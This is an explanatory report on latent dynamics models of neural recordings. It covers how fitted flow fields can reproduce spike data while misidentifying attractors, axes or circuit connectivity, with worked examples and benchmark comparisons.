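# Low-Dimensional Models of Neural Dynamics That Fit the Data but Get the Mechanism Wrong

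## What a latent dynamics model is and what its fit measures

A latent dynamics model is a set of equations that treats the activity of many neurons as a noisy measurement of a few unobserved variables, which change over time by a fixed rule. Neuroscientists fit these models to simultaneous recordings of hundreds or thousands of neurons, and researchers who study artificial recurrent networks (networks whose units feed back onto one another) fit them to the activity of the units. Both uses are motivated by the "computation through dynamics" hypothesis, which holds that a population of neurons computes through the way its joint activity changes over time. On this view, someone who knew the rule governing those changes would know how the population remembers, decides or times a movement.

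Electrodes record spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons fire, but they can't record the rule that governs how neural activity changes over time. Researchers have to work back from the spikes to equations for that rule. The fitted equations often reproduce the recorded activity very well, but a model can match the activity and still have the wrong rule. A good fit is therefore not enough to show that one brain area keeps a memory in a stable state, for example, or that another adds up evidence along a line.

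### Three equations

In notation close to that of Versteeg, McCart and colleagues (2025), in *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*, a collection of simulated test systems for such models, the whole model is:

dz/dt = f(z, u)

n = g(z)

y ~ Poisson(n · Δ)

The latent state z is a short list of numbers. The flow field f gives the speed and direction in which z moves from any point, and with two latent variables it can be drawn as a map of arrows. The inputs u are the signals that reach the population from the senses or other brain areas, and experimenters can rarely observe them. The readout g converts z into a firing rate for each recorded neuron, usually by taking a weighted sum of the latent variables and then an exponential, because a rate cannot be negative. The observation y is the number of spikes in a time bin of width Δ, a random count whose average is the firing rate times Δ. A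 neuron that fires 20 spikes per second produces on average 0.2 spikes in a 10-millisecond bin, so about four bins in five are empty. Because the counts are so sparse and random, researchers can't read z directly from the data. They instead fit the model by a statistical search for an f, a g and a path of z that together make the recorded spikes probable.

A mistake in one equation can cause errors in the others. Rosinski, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Latent Neural Dynamics with Recognition-Parametrised Gaussian Process Dynamical Systems*, warn that a wrong assumption about the noise can distort the latent path or change its apparent number of dimensions. For example, neurons fire in bursts and pause after a spike, but a Poisson count model accounts for neither behavior.

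### One bit of memory

The standard small example is the one-bit flip-flop. A system receives brief pulses, some positive and some negative, and its output has to show the sign of the latest pulse until a new one comes. That fixes the task and leaves the method open. One flow field that does the job with a single latent variable is:

dz/dt = z − z³ + u

Without input, the right-hand side is zero at z = −1, z = 0 and z = +1. These are the fixed points, where the system stays if nothing disturbs it. The slope of f at a fixed point determines whether a small displacement grows or shrinks. At −1 and +1 the slope is −2, so a small displacement shrinks as e^(−2t) and the point is stable. At 0 the slope is +1, so a small displacement grows and the point is unstable. The two stable points store the bit, and the unstable point is the boundary between them.

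Suppose the system is at −1 and a positive pulse arrives. Between −1 and 0, the internal flow pushes the state back toward −1 with a strength of at most about 0.385. A pulse weaker than this shifts the state slightly, and the state returns to −1 when the pulse ends. If a stronger pulse lasts long enough to bring z past 0, the internal flow carries the state the rest of the way to +1 and keeps it there.

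With several latent variables, the slope is replaced by the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of f at the fixed point. Each eigenvalue λ of the Jacobian has a corresponding pattern of activity, which changes as e^(λt) near the fixed point. If the real part of λ is negative, the pattern decays to about 37% of its initial size in one time constant, −1/Re(λ). If the real part is positive, the pattern grows. The pattern also rotates if λ has a nonzero imaginary part.

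Rosinski and colleagues demonstrate their fitting method on a two-variable system with the same layout as the flip-flop, the damped Duffing oscillator:

dz₁/dt = z₂, dz₂/dt = z₁ − z₁³ − 0.3z₂

The outer fixed points, at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), have eigenvalues −0.15 ± 1.41i, so the state spirals into them with a time constant of about 6.7 time units. The origin has eigenvalues +0.86 and −1.16, so it is a saddle, which attracts along one direction and repels along the other. In a system like this, an input pulse flips the bit when it carries the state across the curve of points that flow into the saddle.

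Some memories are continuous, such as the position of an eye or a running total of evidence. A system can hold them with a line attractor, which is a line of stable fixed points. Along the line the eigenvalue is zero, so no flow pushes the state back and inputs add up. A brain is unlikely to achieve an exact zero, so researchers accept an eigenvalue near zero, which means a long time constant. In a model that steps forward in 10-millisecond bins, a pattern that keeps 99% of its size at each step has a time constant of about one second, while one that keeps 99.9% has a time constant of about ten seconds. An error of less than one percent in a fitted number can therefore change whether a paper describes a pattern as a memory or a fading trace.

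For a linear model, a formula gives the fixed point. For a neural network, researchers find fixed points numerically. They start an optimizer at many states that the network has visited, and it adjusts each state to reduce the speed until f is about zero. They then replace f near that point with its first-order Taylor expansion and compute the eigenvalues. *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* follows this procedure for artificial networks that accumulate evidence, and *Cell-type-specific population dynamics of diverse reward computations* searches in the same way for fixed points in networks fitted to calcium imaging from mice. The expansion is accurate only close to the fixed point. The fixed points also move when the input changes, so a list of them is hard to interpret unless the analyst states which input was held constant during the search.

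### The main families of model

A linear dynamical system is the simplest choice. Shenoy and Kao (2021), in *Measurement, manipulation and modeling of brain-wide neural population dynamics*, write it as a step from one time bin to the next. In this report's notation, the step is z(t+1) = Az(t) + Bu(t) and the readout is Cz(t) + d. The matrix A alone determines how the latent state changes without input. Researchers can estimate A by least squares. *Emergent neural dynamics and geometry for generalization in a transitive inference task* does this for the ten largest activity patterns of artificial networks during a delay, reports R² values between 0.5 and 0.9, and then plots the eigenvalues. For spike data, the common method alternates between estimating the latent path and re-estimating the matrices. A linear system has either a single fixed point or a continuous line, plane or larger flat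 space of them, so it cannot have the two separate stable states of the flip-flop.

A switching linear system gets around this by using several linear regimes, each with its own matrix A_k and offset b_k, and a discrete variable that selects the current regime. In the plain version, the probability of a switch doesn't depend on the latent state. Linderman, Blei and colleagues (2016), in *Recurrent Switching Linear Dynamical Systems*, make it depend on the state, which divides the space into regions with flat boundaries. They fit the model by Gibbs sampling, drawing each group of unknowns in turn given all the others. After fitting 10,000 simulated time steps of a state circling an oval track, their version generated oval paths, whereas the plain version produced paths quite unlike the true ones because it left each regime after a random time. Each regime has a fixed point at (I − A_k)⁻¹b_k.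 *Human brain dynamics and spatiotemporal trajectories during threat processing* uses this formula, with the input set to zero and stability assumed, and interprets the result as an attractor of brain activity. When switches depend on the latent state, however, the formula can give a point outside the regime's own region, and the state may switch to another regime before reaching it.

Sequential autoencoders replace the matrices with recurrent neural networks. The best known is LFADS (Latent Factor Analysis via Dynamical Systems), which Sussillo, Abbott and colleagues introduced in 2016. An encoder network reads the spikes of a whole trial, forwards and backwards, and outputs a probability distribution over starting states. A second network, the generator, runs forward from a state sampled from this distribution. Weighted sums of its units' activity give a small set of factors, and the factors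 give the firing rates through an exponential. A third network can supply inferred inputs where the generator alone cannot account for the data. Training maximizes the log-likelihood of the spikes minus a penalty that grows as the distributions of starting states and inputs move away from simple default distributions. This difference is a lower bound on the true log-likelihood.

An autoencoder can reconstruct its input simply by copying it to the output. *BrainWideBench* (2026) describes the current remedy, coordinated dropout, which corrupts a random subset of the input counts and scores the reconstruction only on those. The paper also follows AutoLFADS, a version of LFADS that tunes the strengths of the penalties automatically. In *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, AutoLFADS trains many models in parallel, ranks them by performance on held-out data,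 and replaces the poor ones with slightly altered copies of the best, so held-out performance determines which flow field the scientist interprets.

Calling LFADS "low-dimensional" can mislead, because it has few factors but its dynamics evolve in the generator's state, which can be much larger. *Dynamical flexible inference of nonlinear latent factors and structures* makes this point when it gives the LFADS generator a 64-dimensional state for a comparison, and the mouse study of reward used 256 generator units for 32 factors. The search for fixed points in such a model takes place in the generator's larger state space.

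Neural differential equations model dz/dt directly. A feedforward network computes the velocity at each point, and a numerical solver integrates it to produce a trajectory. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Inferring Latent Dynamics Underlying Neural Population Activity via Neural Differential Equations*, combined this with noisy sensory inputs and Poisson spikes. Versteeg, Sedler and Pandarinath (2022), in *Expressive architectures enhance interpretability of dynamics-based neural population models*, explain that the number of units in a recurrent network sets both the dimension of the state and how complicated its flow can be. A neural differential equation allows the two to be set separately. Their model could have a three-dimensional state and still compute the velocity with 128 hidden units. They trained it to maximize the Poisson likelihood, adding later time steps gradually because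 training could otherwise collapse the dynamics to the origin. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-field inference from neural data using deep recurrent networks*, applied a related model, in which the latent state itself can be noisy, to spikes from frontal areas of rats.

There are three reasons to keep z small. The activity of neurons in a population tends to rise and fall together, so a few patterns account for much of a recording. People can look at a flow field in two or three dimensions but not in sixty-four. Spare dimensions also leave room for latent activity that the real system does not have. It is less clear how small z should be. Versteeg and colleagues, in the benchmark paper, call the dimensionality of neural dynamics an open question and suspect that the range of animal behaviour requires far more dimensions than the three of a typical textbook attractor.

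### What the scores grade

The basic measure of fit is the likelihood of held-out data, the probability that the fitted model assigns to spikes outside its training set. Another is variance explained, R², where 1 is a perfect match. Researchers can compute R² against the true firing rates in a simulation, but these rates are unknown in a real recording. There, they often compare the model's predictions with the average response over repeated trials, which treats every difference between trials as noise.

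Co-smoothing is the most widely shared yardstick. The evaluator withholds some neurons on the test trials, gives the model the others, and scores its predicted rates for the withheld ones. In bits per spike, the score is

[L(n; y) − L(n̄; y)] / (S · ln 2)

where L is the Poisson log-likelihood of the withheld spikes y, n the predicted rates, n̄ each neuron's constant average rate, and S the number of spikes. Zero means that the model does no better than the average. For a feel of the scale, take a neuron that fires at 20 spikes per second half of the time and is silent otherwise. Its average is 10, a perfect prediction doubles the rate at every spike, and the score is one bit per spike.

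*Neural Latents Benchmark '21* (Pei, Ye and colleagues, 2021) made co-smoothing the main measure of a public competition on recordings from monkeys. Competitors submit predicted firing rates in 5-millisecond bins, and a server compares them with private data. The main dataset has 182 neurons from motor areas, recorded during 2,869 reaches through a virtual maze. A smaller one has 65 neurons from a somatosensory area, recorded while a device unexpectedly bumped the monkey's arm on half of the trials. The table gives scores for the five starting methods in bits per spike. Forward prediction means predicting all neurons at later time points.

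| Method | Rule for how activity evolves | Co-smoothing, maze | Co-smoothing, arm bumps | Forward prediction, maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed spikes | none | 0.211 | 0.154 | – |
| Gaussian-process factor analysis | smooth latent variables | 0.187 | 0.168 | – |
| Switching linear system | several linear regimes | 0.219 | 0.187 | −1.020 |
| Neural Data Transformer | none | 0.329 | 0.267 | 0.209 |
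| AutoLFADS | recurrent network | 0.346 | 0.259 | 0.239 |

The transformer in the table relates the time bins of a trial to one another and has no f, meaning no explicit rule that steps a latent state forward. It still comes within 5% of AutoLFADS on the maze and scores slightly higher on the arm bumps. The scores also don't fully agree on how well a model captures activity. On the maze, Gaussian-process factor analysis does worse than plain smoothing when measured by co-smoothing, but far better when measured by R² against trial averages (0.518 against 0.183).

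Pei and colleagues wanted a measure that would work for models of any structure, and they list measures of interpretability as future work. In the procedure described in *When predict can also explain* (Dabholkar and Barak, 2024), an encoder uses the visible neurons over the full trial to estimate the latent state at each moment, and a readout converts that state into rates for the hidden neurons at the same moment. The flow field f is not in the formula, but it affects the score indirectly in a model such as LFADS. There, every predicted rate comes from a path that the generator produced, so a generator that could not produce the recorded paths would score badly. A good score is therefore some evidence about f, but only along those paths, and only together with any inputs the model inferred.

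Forward prediction comes closer to testing f, because the model has to predict later activity without using any of it as input. It suits the maze data, where activity during a reach follows largely from the state just before it, but is less suited to data with unpredictable inputs, which make a model's forecast inaccurate even when its f is correct. The transformer also does fairly well at forward prediction.

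### Forecast, flow field, circuit

Suppose a model with two stable states fits recordings from an animal doing the one-bit task. A researcher might use it to predict that, after a positive pulse, a particular neuron's firing rate will rise to 20 spikes per second and stay there. The researcher can check this prediction directly against held-out data.

The researcher might also claim that the flow field is right, meaning that the population really has two stable states with a saddle between them. This claim implies how activity would evolve from states it did not visit in the recordings. A push that stops short of the boundary between the two stable states should die out, and a push beyond it should switch the memory to the other state.

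A claim about the circuit goes further still and specifies which cells produce the flow and through which connections. Two groups of neurons that inhibit each other can create two stable states, as in the decision network that Rosinski and colleagues simulate, but so can a single group that excites itself strongly enough. A correct flow field would not distinguish these two circuits, although a drug that blocks inhibition would affect them very differently. Shenoy and Kao also point to a "realism gap" between recurrent network models and neural circuits, because the models typically use smooth rates and fixed weights, whereas real neurons spike and their synapses change.

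All the scores above measure the forecast. Versteeg and colleagues state in the benchmark paper that even near-perfect reconstruction does not imply an accurate f. The flip-flop shows how this could happen. The state spends nearly all its time near the two stable points and may cross the region around the saddle in a few bins, so there is very little data about the part of the flow that determines whether the memory flips. When does a good forecast support a claim about the flow field, and what more is needed to support a claim about the circuit?

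## What recordings leave undetermined

Even if an experimenter could record every neuron in a population without error and for unlimited time, the data would rule out many models but leave several. A model is identifiable if ideal data would single it out, up to a class of changes that everyone agrees are harmless. *Conditionally Identifiable Latent Representation for Multivariate Time Series with Structural Dynamics* (2026) defines this formally for latent variables. They are identifiable up to a class of transformations if, whenever two models assign the same probabilities to the observations, some transformation in that class turns one model's latent variables into the other's. The definition does not specify how large the class is, and a change that is harmless for a forecast may matter for a claim about mechanism.

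For latent dynamics models, recording more data of the same kind does not determine the axes of the latent space, the flow field in regions the activity never reached, or the connections that produce the flow.

### The choice of axes

A linear model without input has a latent state that evolves as z(t+1) = Az(t) and a readout Cz(t). Replacing z with Tz, where T is any invertible matrix, changes A to TAT⁻¹. If C also changes to CT⁻¹, the model predicts exactly the same activity for every neuron. Valente, Ostojic and Pillow (2021), in *Probing the relationship between linear dynamical systems and low-rank recurrent neural network*, point out that this also holds for a model with noise, as long as the covariances of the noise and of the starting state change to match.

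A two-variable case shows what can go wrong:

A = [[0.9, 0], [0, 0.5]], T = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], TAT⁻¹ = [[0.9, −0.4], [0, 0.5]]

In the original model, the two latent variables do not affect each other. One keeps 90% of its size at each step and the other keeps 50%. The change of axes replaces the first variable with the sum of the two and leaves the second alone. This puts a −0.4 in the top row of the matrix, which makes it look as if the second variable inhibits the first.

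Changing the axes does not change the neurons' activity. If the original model starts at (1, 1), a neuron with readout weights 1 and 2 has activity 3, and one step later its activity is 0.9 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.9. On the new axes, the same starting state is (2, 1) and the same neuron has weights 1 and 1, so its activity is again 3. The next state is (0.9 × 2 − 0.4 × 1, 0.5) = (1.4, 0.5), which again gives 1.9. A wiring diagram drawn from the second matrix would include an inhibitory arrow for the −0.4, even though that entry comes entirely from the choice of axes.

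Both versions have eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.5, so the time constants, about 9.5 and 1.4 steps, can be reported safely. This is also why Rosinski and colleagues fit a linear map from the inferred latent state to the true one before computing R² when they test their method on a simulated oscillator.

### Non-normal connectivity

The angles between eigenvectors do depend on the axes, and much neuroscience theory concerns those angles. A matrix is normal if AAᵀ = AᵀA. *Latent Projection for Latent Planning* (2026), which builds normality into a machine-learning model, explains that a real normal matrix splits the space into perpendicular lines and planes that evolve independently. The state shrinks or grows along each line, and in each plane it also rotates.

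The eigenvectors of a non-normal matrix are not perpendicular, so two large patterns of activity can point in nearly opposite directions and almost cancel. If one decays faster than the other, they stop cancelling and the total activity grows for a while, even though each pattern is shrinking. *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* uses this kind of growth to model the burst of activity after a sound ends. Non-normal connectivity can also contain a feedforward chain, in which one pattern passes a signal to the next.

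In the example above, the diagonal matrix is normal. After the change of axes, the eigenvectors are (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart, so the new matrix is non-normal. With a larger shear, T = [[1, 5], [0, 1]], the matrix becomes [[0.9, −2], [0, 0.5]]. The state (0, 1) then moves to (−2, 0.5), and its distance from the origin roughly doubles in one step. On the original axes, the same step goes from (−5, 1) to (−4.5, 0.5), so both coordinates decay.

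Any matrix with a full set of eigenvectors becomes normal under some choice of axes, so we can't say whether the fitted A is non-normal without first fixing the axes.

Process noise, the random perturbations to the latent state at each step, can fix them. Suppose the noise is isotropic, meaning equally strong in every direction and uncorrelated between directions. Its covariance is then σ²I, which becomes σ²TTᵀ after a change of axes. For the first shear above, TTᵀ is [[2, 1], [1, 1]], so the noise becomes stronger along one axis and correlated between the two. Only rotations, reflections and uniform rescalings keep the noise isotropic, and none of them alters an angle. If the noise is isotropic on some known set of axes, non-normality on those axes is a property of the system.

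A modeller can nearly always choose axes on which the fitted noise looks isotropic. Non-normality on those axes is relative to the noise, which is legitimate to measure but needs to be stated. Another common convention makes the columns of the readout perpendicular and of unit length, so that distance in the latent space equals distance in neural activity. The two conventions can give different amounts of non-normality for the same fitted model. The connection matrix of an actual network doesn't have this problem, because each axis is a neuron.

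Stronger assumptions reduce the ambiguity further. *Disentangling Continuous-Time Latent Dynamics* (2026) proves that if the same system runs under two suitably different noise regimes, the latent coordinates are determined up to reordering, rescaling and a constant shift. *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) for learning the latent components* (2022) instead assumes that few latent variables are active at once, and recovers the readout up to order and sign. It is unclear how much of this carries over to the usual models of neural data. A similar proof in *Conditionally Identifiable Latent Representation* fails when the latent variables influence one another or the noise is Gaussian, and both are true of the standard linear dynamical system.

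### Bending the axes

A nonlinear model allows more than shears and rotations. Any smooth, invertible change of coordinates w = h(z) gives an equivalent model, provided the readout can absorb it. Take the flip-flop flow from earlier, dz/dt = z − z³, and let w = eᶻ. The flow becomes

dw/dt = w(ln w − (ln w)³)

with fixed points at about 0.37, 1 and 2.72 instead of −1, 0 and +1. The slopes there are still −2, +1 and −2. But the boundary between the two memories, which used to lie exactly halfway, is now 0.63 from one and 1.72 from the other. A researcher who saw only the second version might conclude that one memory is much more fragile.

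A smooth change of coordinates preserves the number of fixed points, the stability and eigenvalues of each, the existence and period of any closed loop, and which starting states end up where. It can change distances, angles, speeds and the straightness of a path. Data could therefore support the claim that a population has two stable states, but whether a line attractor is straight depends partly on the choice of axes.

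Artificial networks have the same problem. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) transformed the internal representations of an image network without changing its function. More extreme transformations distorted the similarities between images more and changed which images were nearest neighbours.

The Jacobian's eigenvalues are invariant under a change of coordinates only at exact fixed points. Where the flow is slow but not zero, the Jacobian gains an extra term that depends on how the new coordinates bend. This term is proportional to the speed, so it is small at a very slow point, but even a small term matters when an eigenvalue is close to zero, as it is in an approximate line attractor.

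Restricting the readout reduces the ambiguity, provided neurons obey the restriction. If every firing rate is the exponential of a weighted sum of z's components, and the weights are varied enough to determine z, then only linear changes and shifts of z remain undetermined. Even fairly favourable theorems for nonlinear systems leave some ambiguity. *Identifying latent state transition in non-linear dynamical systems* (2024) lists assumptions that fix the latent variables up to their order and an arbitrary invertible stretching of each one, so distances along an axis stay undetermined.

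### Places the activity never went

Coordinate changes are mostly a problem of description. A worse one is that data constrain f only near the recorded paths.

Suppose every recording of the flip-flop comes from trials on which z stayed above 0.5. Adding (0.5 − z)² to the flow wherever z is below 0.5 gives an altered flow that is still smooth enough for any standard analysis. It matches the true flow on every recorded path, so no number of additional trials above 0.5 could distinguish the two models. Below 0.5, however, the altered flow is positive everywhere, which removes the fixed points at −1 and 0. The altered system has only one stable state and cannot store a bit.

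Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024) formalized this observation in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*. They consider systems with several attractors, sets of states where activity eventually settles. Each attractor has a basin, the set of starting states that lead to it. They call a problem strictly learnable if every model with zero error on the basins used for training also has zero error on the others. They prove that the problem is not strictly learnable for flexible models that can approximate any smooth flow, because infinitely many flow fields reproduce the training basins perfectly but have at least some fixed amount of error elsewhere. The proof does not depend on the loss function used in training.

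Göring and colleagues consider a fitted system correct if it is topologically conjugate to the true one, which means that a continuous, invertible map carries the paths of one onto the paths of the other in step with time. This is looser than requiring a smooth change of coordinates. For example, the map y = x|x| makes dx/dt = −x and dy/dt = −2y conjugate, although y decays twice as fast as x, so conjugacy alone would not determine the time constant of a memory. Their working test is stricter about numbers. It compares the signs of the long-run rates at which nearby paths separate or converge, requires the largest rate to match within a tolerance, and checks that the attractors lie close together.

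A theorem about what could happen does not rule out training finding the right answer. Göring and colleagues tested this on a Duffing oscillator with two attractors, the same kind of system that Rosinski and colleagues used. They trained three common types of model, 50 times each, on four paths from one basin. The models reproduced those paths but failed to generalize properly to the other basin. Adding data from both basins quickly helped, but no amount of extra data from the first basin alone did.

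They then took 20 recurrent networks that already reproduced both basins correctly and retrained each one 20 times on data from a single basin. The error in that basin stayed about the same, but the error in the other rose about twentyfold. The correct parameters lay at a saddle of the training loss, not at a minimum, and removing the second basin's data opened more directions in which the optimizer could drift away. Initialization also introduced a bias, because networks with the usual random weights started with a single fixed point. Larger initial weights gave richer dynamics but made the networks almost impossible to train.

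SINDy uses prior knowledge of the equations by building f from a list of candidate terms, such as z and z³. If the list contains the right terms, SINDy can recover every basin from one path, unless that path satisfies an algebraic equation in those terms. On the circle x² + y² = 1, for instance, the data cannot separate the constant 1 from x² + y². When Göring and colleagues left the cubic term off the list for the Duffing system, the method got the flow right only locally. Nobody knows the right list for the brain, and adding every term anyone can think of gives the problem too many solutions again.

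### Can a model guess the missing basin?

Norton, Zhang and Girvan (2025), in *Learning Beyond Experience*, reported an apparent counterexample using reservoir computers, which are recurrent networks whose random connections stay fixed while training adjusts only a linear output layer. A reservoir of 75 units, trained on ten paths from one basin of a Duffing system, predicted the second attractor in about the right place. It also assigned most new starting states to the correct basin, with errors mainly near the boundary.

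The result depended on where the training paths began. The true attractors were at about ±3.16. The reservoir reproduced the unseen basin well when the researchers drew both starting coordinates from between −10 and 10. When they narrowed the range to between −4 and 4, it missed the second attractor and sent paths to a spurious one near 1.11.

Another test used a pendulum swinging over three magnets, whose basins interlock in a nearly fractal pattern. A reservoir of 2,500 units, trained on 100 paths that all ended at one magnet, chose the correct magnet for about 67% of new starts. Guessing the magnet nearest to the pendulum when the forecast began was correct for 47%. Only 9 of 90,000 predictions ended at an attractor that doesn't exist. In one of the unseen basins, though, the sample forecasts settled into a small loop around the magnet where the real pendulum comes to rest. A neuroscientist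 who found such a loop in a fitted model might well conclude that the real system oscillates.

None of this contradicts the theorem. As Norton and colleagues acknowledge, the flow in one region does not determine the flow in another, so a model that gets the unseen region right must do so because of some built-in preference. They suggest that their regression favours small output weights and hence simple solutions. Assuming simplicity happened to work for a pendulum and a Duffing oscillator, but nobody knows whether it would work for a cortical circuit. Recordings from a memory task seem closer to their failing case, because activity spends most of its time near the stable states.

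*A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes the other extreme, "context parroting", in which the model only matches the current state to a recorded one and outputs whatever came next in the recording. In its tests on systems that had settled at a fixed point or into a repeating cycle of discrete states, the setting with the lowest reconstruction error was this pure replay. Replay cannot generalize to new starting states, so the best-scoring model on such data may contain no usable rule.

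With real recordings, scarce data is a further problem. Rosinski and colleagues fitted their model to activity from the anterior lateral motor cortex of mice, an area involved in planning, while the animals remembered which way to lick. The example session had 59 neurons and 163 trials. The model's flow field supported the two stable states that earlier work had proposed, but it also contained a fixed point that the researchers judged to be erroneous and that reappeared under different random seeds. Such agreement across seeds, though often taken as reassurance, may only mean that the method filled the gap in the data the same way every time.

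### Many circuits, one latent variable

Suppose now that the flow field is right everywhere. The connections behind it are still open, and low-rank networks show why in a few lines. A low-rank network is a recurrent network whose connection matrix is built from a few pairs of vectors. With a single pair, m and n, the weight from neuron j to neuron i is mᵢnⱼ, and the activity x of a linear network follows

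dx/dt = −x + m(n·x)

where time is in units of a single neuron's time constant. The recurrent input always points along m. If the activity lies along m as well, so that x = κm, one number describes the whole population:

dκ/dt = −κ + (n·m)κ

The dynamics of κ depend on the individual weights only through the product n·m. If this product is 0.9, then dκ/dt = −0.1κ, and the population holds a signal ten times as long as a single neuron would.

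The table gives three networks of 100 neurons. Every entry of m is 1 in all three, but they differ in n, which sets the strength of each neuron's outgoing connections.

| Network | Outgoing weight, neurons 1–50 | Outgoing weight, neurons 51–100 | n·m | Time constant | After silencing neurons 51–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform excitation | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.9 | 10 | 1.8 |
| Half the neurons send nothing | 0.018 | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |
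| Excitation and inhibition | 0.027 | −0.009 | 0.9 | 10 | activity grows without limit |

If all three networks start from the same point along m, each of the 100 neurons has the same activity in every network at all later times. Yet half the cells in the second network have no influence on the rest, while in the third those cells are inhibitory and keep the activity of the rest from growing uncontrollably. The last column suggests why interventions can identify the mechanism when recordings cannot.

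The networks also differ in normality, measured here on fixed axes rather than chosen ones. *Coding with transient trajectories in recurrent neural networks* explains that the symmetric part of the connection matrix, (J + Jᵀ)/2, determines whether a network can amplify activity before it decays. With the decay term above, some starting states grow at first if the largest eigenvalue of this symmetric part exceeds 1. That eigenvalue is 0.90 for the uniform network, 1.09 for the second and 1.46 for the third. The starting states that grow do not lie along m, so the activity in the example never shows this difference.

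### From latent model to network and back

Researchers often call a latent linear model descriptive and a recurrent network mechanistic. Valente and colleagues asked when one can be converted into the other. In discrete time, they write a low-rank network as y(t+1) = MNᵀy(t) plus noise, where y is the activity of all the neurons and M and N each have r columns. Without noise, activity stays in the r-dimensional space that the columns of M span, and the latent dynamics are given by the r × r matrix A = NᵀM. When r is 1, A is the n·m of the example.

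Noise pushes activity off the space of M, and the part of the push that lies along N feeds back into later activity. A latent model that reproduces the network therefore has to track both spaces and may need up to 2r dimensions, and the noise covariance must also satisfy a condition. Because of this feedback, a noisy recording contains some information about N. The exact tie between the three networks above holds only for activity that stays along m.

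Converting a latent linear model into a network is harder than the reverse. In the latent model, each observation is a noisy view of the state, so earlier observations help to predict the next one. In the network, the current activity of all the neurons contains everything useful for that prediction. The conversion is therefore exact only in special cases, such as when the observation noise doesn't overlap with the latent dimensions. It is nearly exact when the neurons far outnumber the latent variables and have random readout weights. Valente and colleagues illustrate this with one latent variable that keeps 97% of its size at each step. With 3 neurons, the network matched the latent model's correlations at a lag of one step but not at longer lags. With 100 neurons, the mismatch almost disappeared.

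The two kinds of model thus fit large recordings equally well, which should worry anyone who prefers the network because it sounds more mechanistic. Without observation noise, the converted network has connections J = CA(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ, which depend only on the readout C and the latent dynamics A. With A = 0.9 and the example's m as C, the formula gives a weight of 0.009 between every pair of neurons, so the conversion produces the uniform network whichever of the three networks generated the activity.

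### Inferring the connections directly

Estimating the weights from the activity of individual cells, without latent variables, can also give the wrong connections. Das and Fiete (2020), in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*, found that even sophisticated methods with unlimited data from every cell tend to infer connections between highly correlated neurons that are not connected.

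Suppose neuron 1 drives neurons 2 and 3, so that their activity is correlated. A good method should attribute the correlation to neuron 1 and leave 2 and 3 unconnected, which statisticians call explaining away. When a method instead infers a connection between 2 and 3, Das and Fiete trace the error to a mismatch between the network's true dynamics and the model used for inference. Some mismatch is unavoidable with a real brain, and its effects are severe in strongly recurrent circuits, where correlations are high. Unlike the three networks in the table, where several circuits fit equally well, this mismatch leads to a single wrong answer, and more data only increase the statistical confidence in it. Das and Fiete suggest that driving the circuit far from its usual state with a simple suppressive input might reduce the bias.

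A wide range of circuits can fit the same recordings or produce the same target activity. *Interplay between external inputs and recurrent dynamics during movement preparation and execution* fitted a network model to motor cortex recordings and found essentially the same error over a large region of connection strengths. The region ran from no recurrent connections to strong ones between neurons that prefer similar directions of movement. *Geometric framework to predict structure from function in neural networks* generated about 4,500 networks that approximated one set of target fixed points. The targets determined some combinations of weights and only partly restricted others, so a claim about a determined combination could be sound even when the full wiring is unknown.

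A better choice of statistic can sometimes distinguish between models that otherwise fit the same recordings. *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* compared a strongly recurrent network, with a recurrence of about 0.82 on the paper's scale, to a weakly recurrent one at 0.1. With stronger external input, the weakly recurrent network matched two of the three summary statistics of the variances and covariances in the recordings, but it missed the third by a wide margin. Only strong recurrence reproduced the third. This result holds within one family of network models, but it came from recordings made without any intervention.

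## Tests on systems whose equations are known

Researchers cannot check a flow field fitted to brain recordings against the true one, which is unknown, but they can run this check on a system whose equations they know. They record the system's activity, analyze the recordings without using the equations, and compare the result with the truth.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience analyses to a computer chip, the MOS 6502. This was the processor of the Apple I, and a nearly identical version ran an early Atari games console. Engineers had already photographed the chip, traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors and built a simulator accurate enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording treated three of these games as the chip's behaviors. Their analyses ranged from wiring diagrams and lesions to the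 activity of single transistors and of the whole device. They had far better data than any neuroscientist has, including the state of every transistor at every moment.

In the lesion experiment, Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time from a simulated microprocessor and checked whether each of three games still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors changed nothing, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game, because they implement simple functions, such as addition, that one game needs at startup and another doesn't. A careless reader might wrongly conclude that a transistor was specific to Donkey Kong. The wiring diagram was also hard to interpret. A clustering algorithm sorted transistors into several types by their connections, although the chip has only one physical type.

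Jonas and Kording concluded that the analyses found real structure in the microprocessor but missed the hierarchy of registers, instruction decoder and arithmetic unit that computer engineering students learn. They recommended trying methods on known systems before trusting them on brains. The chip is an especially harsh test for latent dynamics models, because its parts switch between two states in time with a clock, and nothing suggests that a few smooth variables govern them. A method could fail on the chip and still work on a cortical circuit, so a fairer test needs a known system that is more like a neural circuit.

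### From a trained network to simulated spikes

Modelers have often tested their methods on the Lorenz system, a set of three equations whose solutions never settle down and soon diverge even from nearby starting points. In their Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark, Versteeg and colleagues reject it and similar chaotic systems as stand-ins for neural circuits. The Lorenz system performs no task and probably has far fewer dimensions than a brain. Networks trained on tasks also tend to be less chaotic, presumably because unpredictable dynamics would make behavior unreliable. And because the Lorenz system receives no input, testing a method only on Lorenz data doesn't show whether it can distinguish changes in activity that arise within a system from those caused from outside.

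The benchmark instead uses artificial networks trained on three tasks. The easiest is a three-bit version of the flip-flop, with a separate noisy input channel for each bit. Trained networks typically store the eight possible bit combinations as stable fixed points at the corners of a cube, with unstable fixed points along the edges, where the state crosses when a bit flips.

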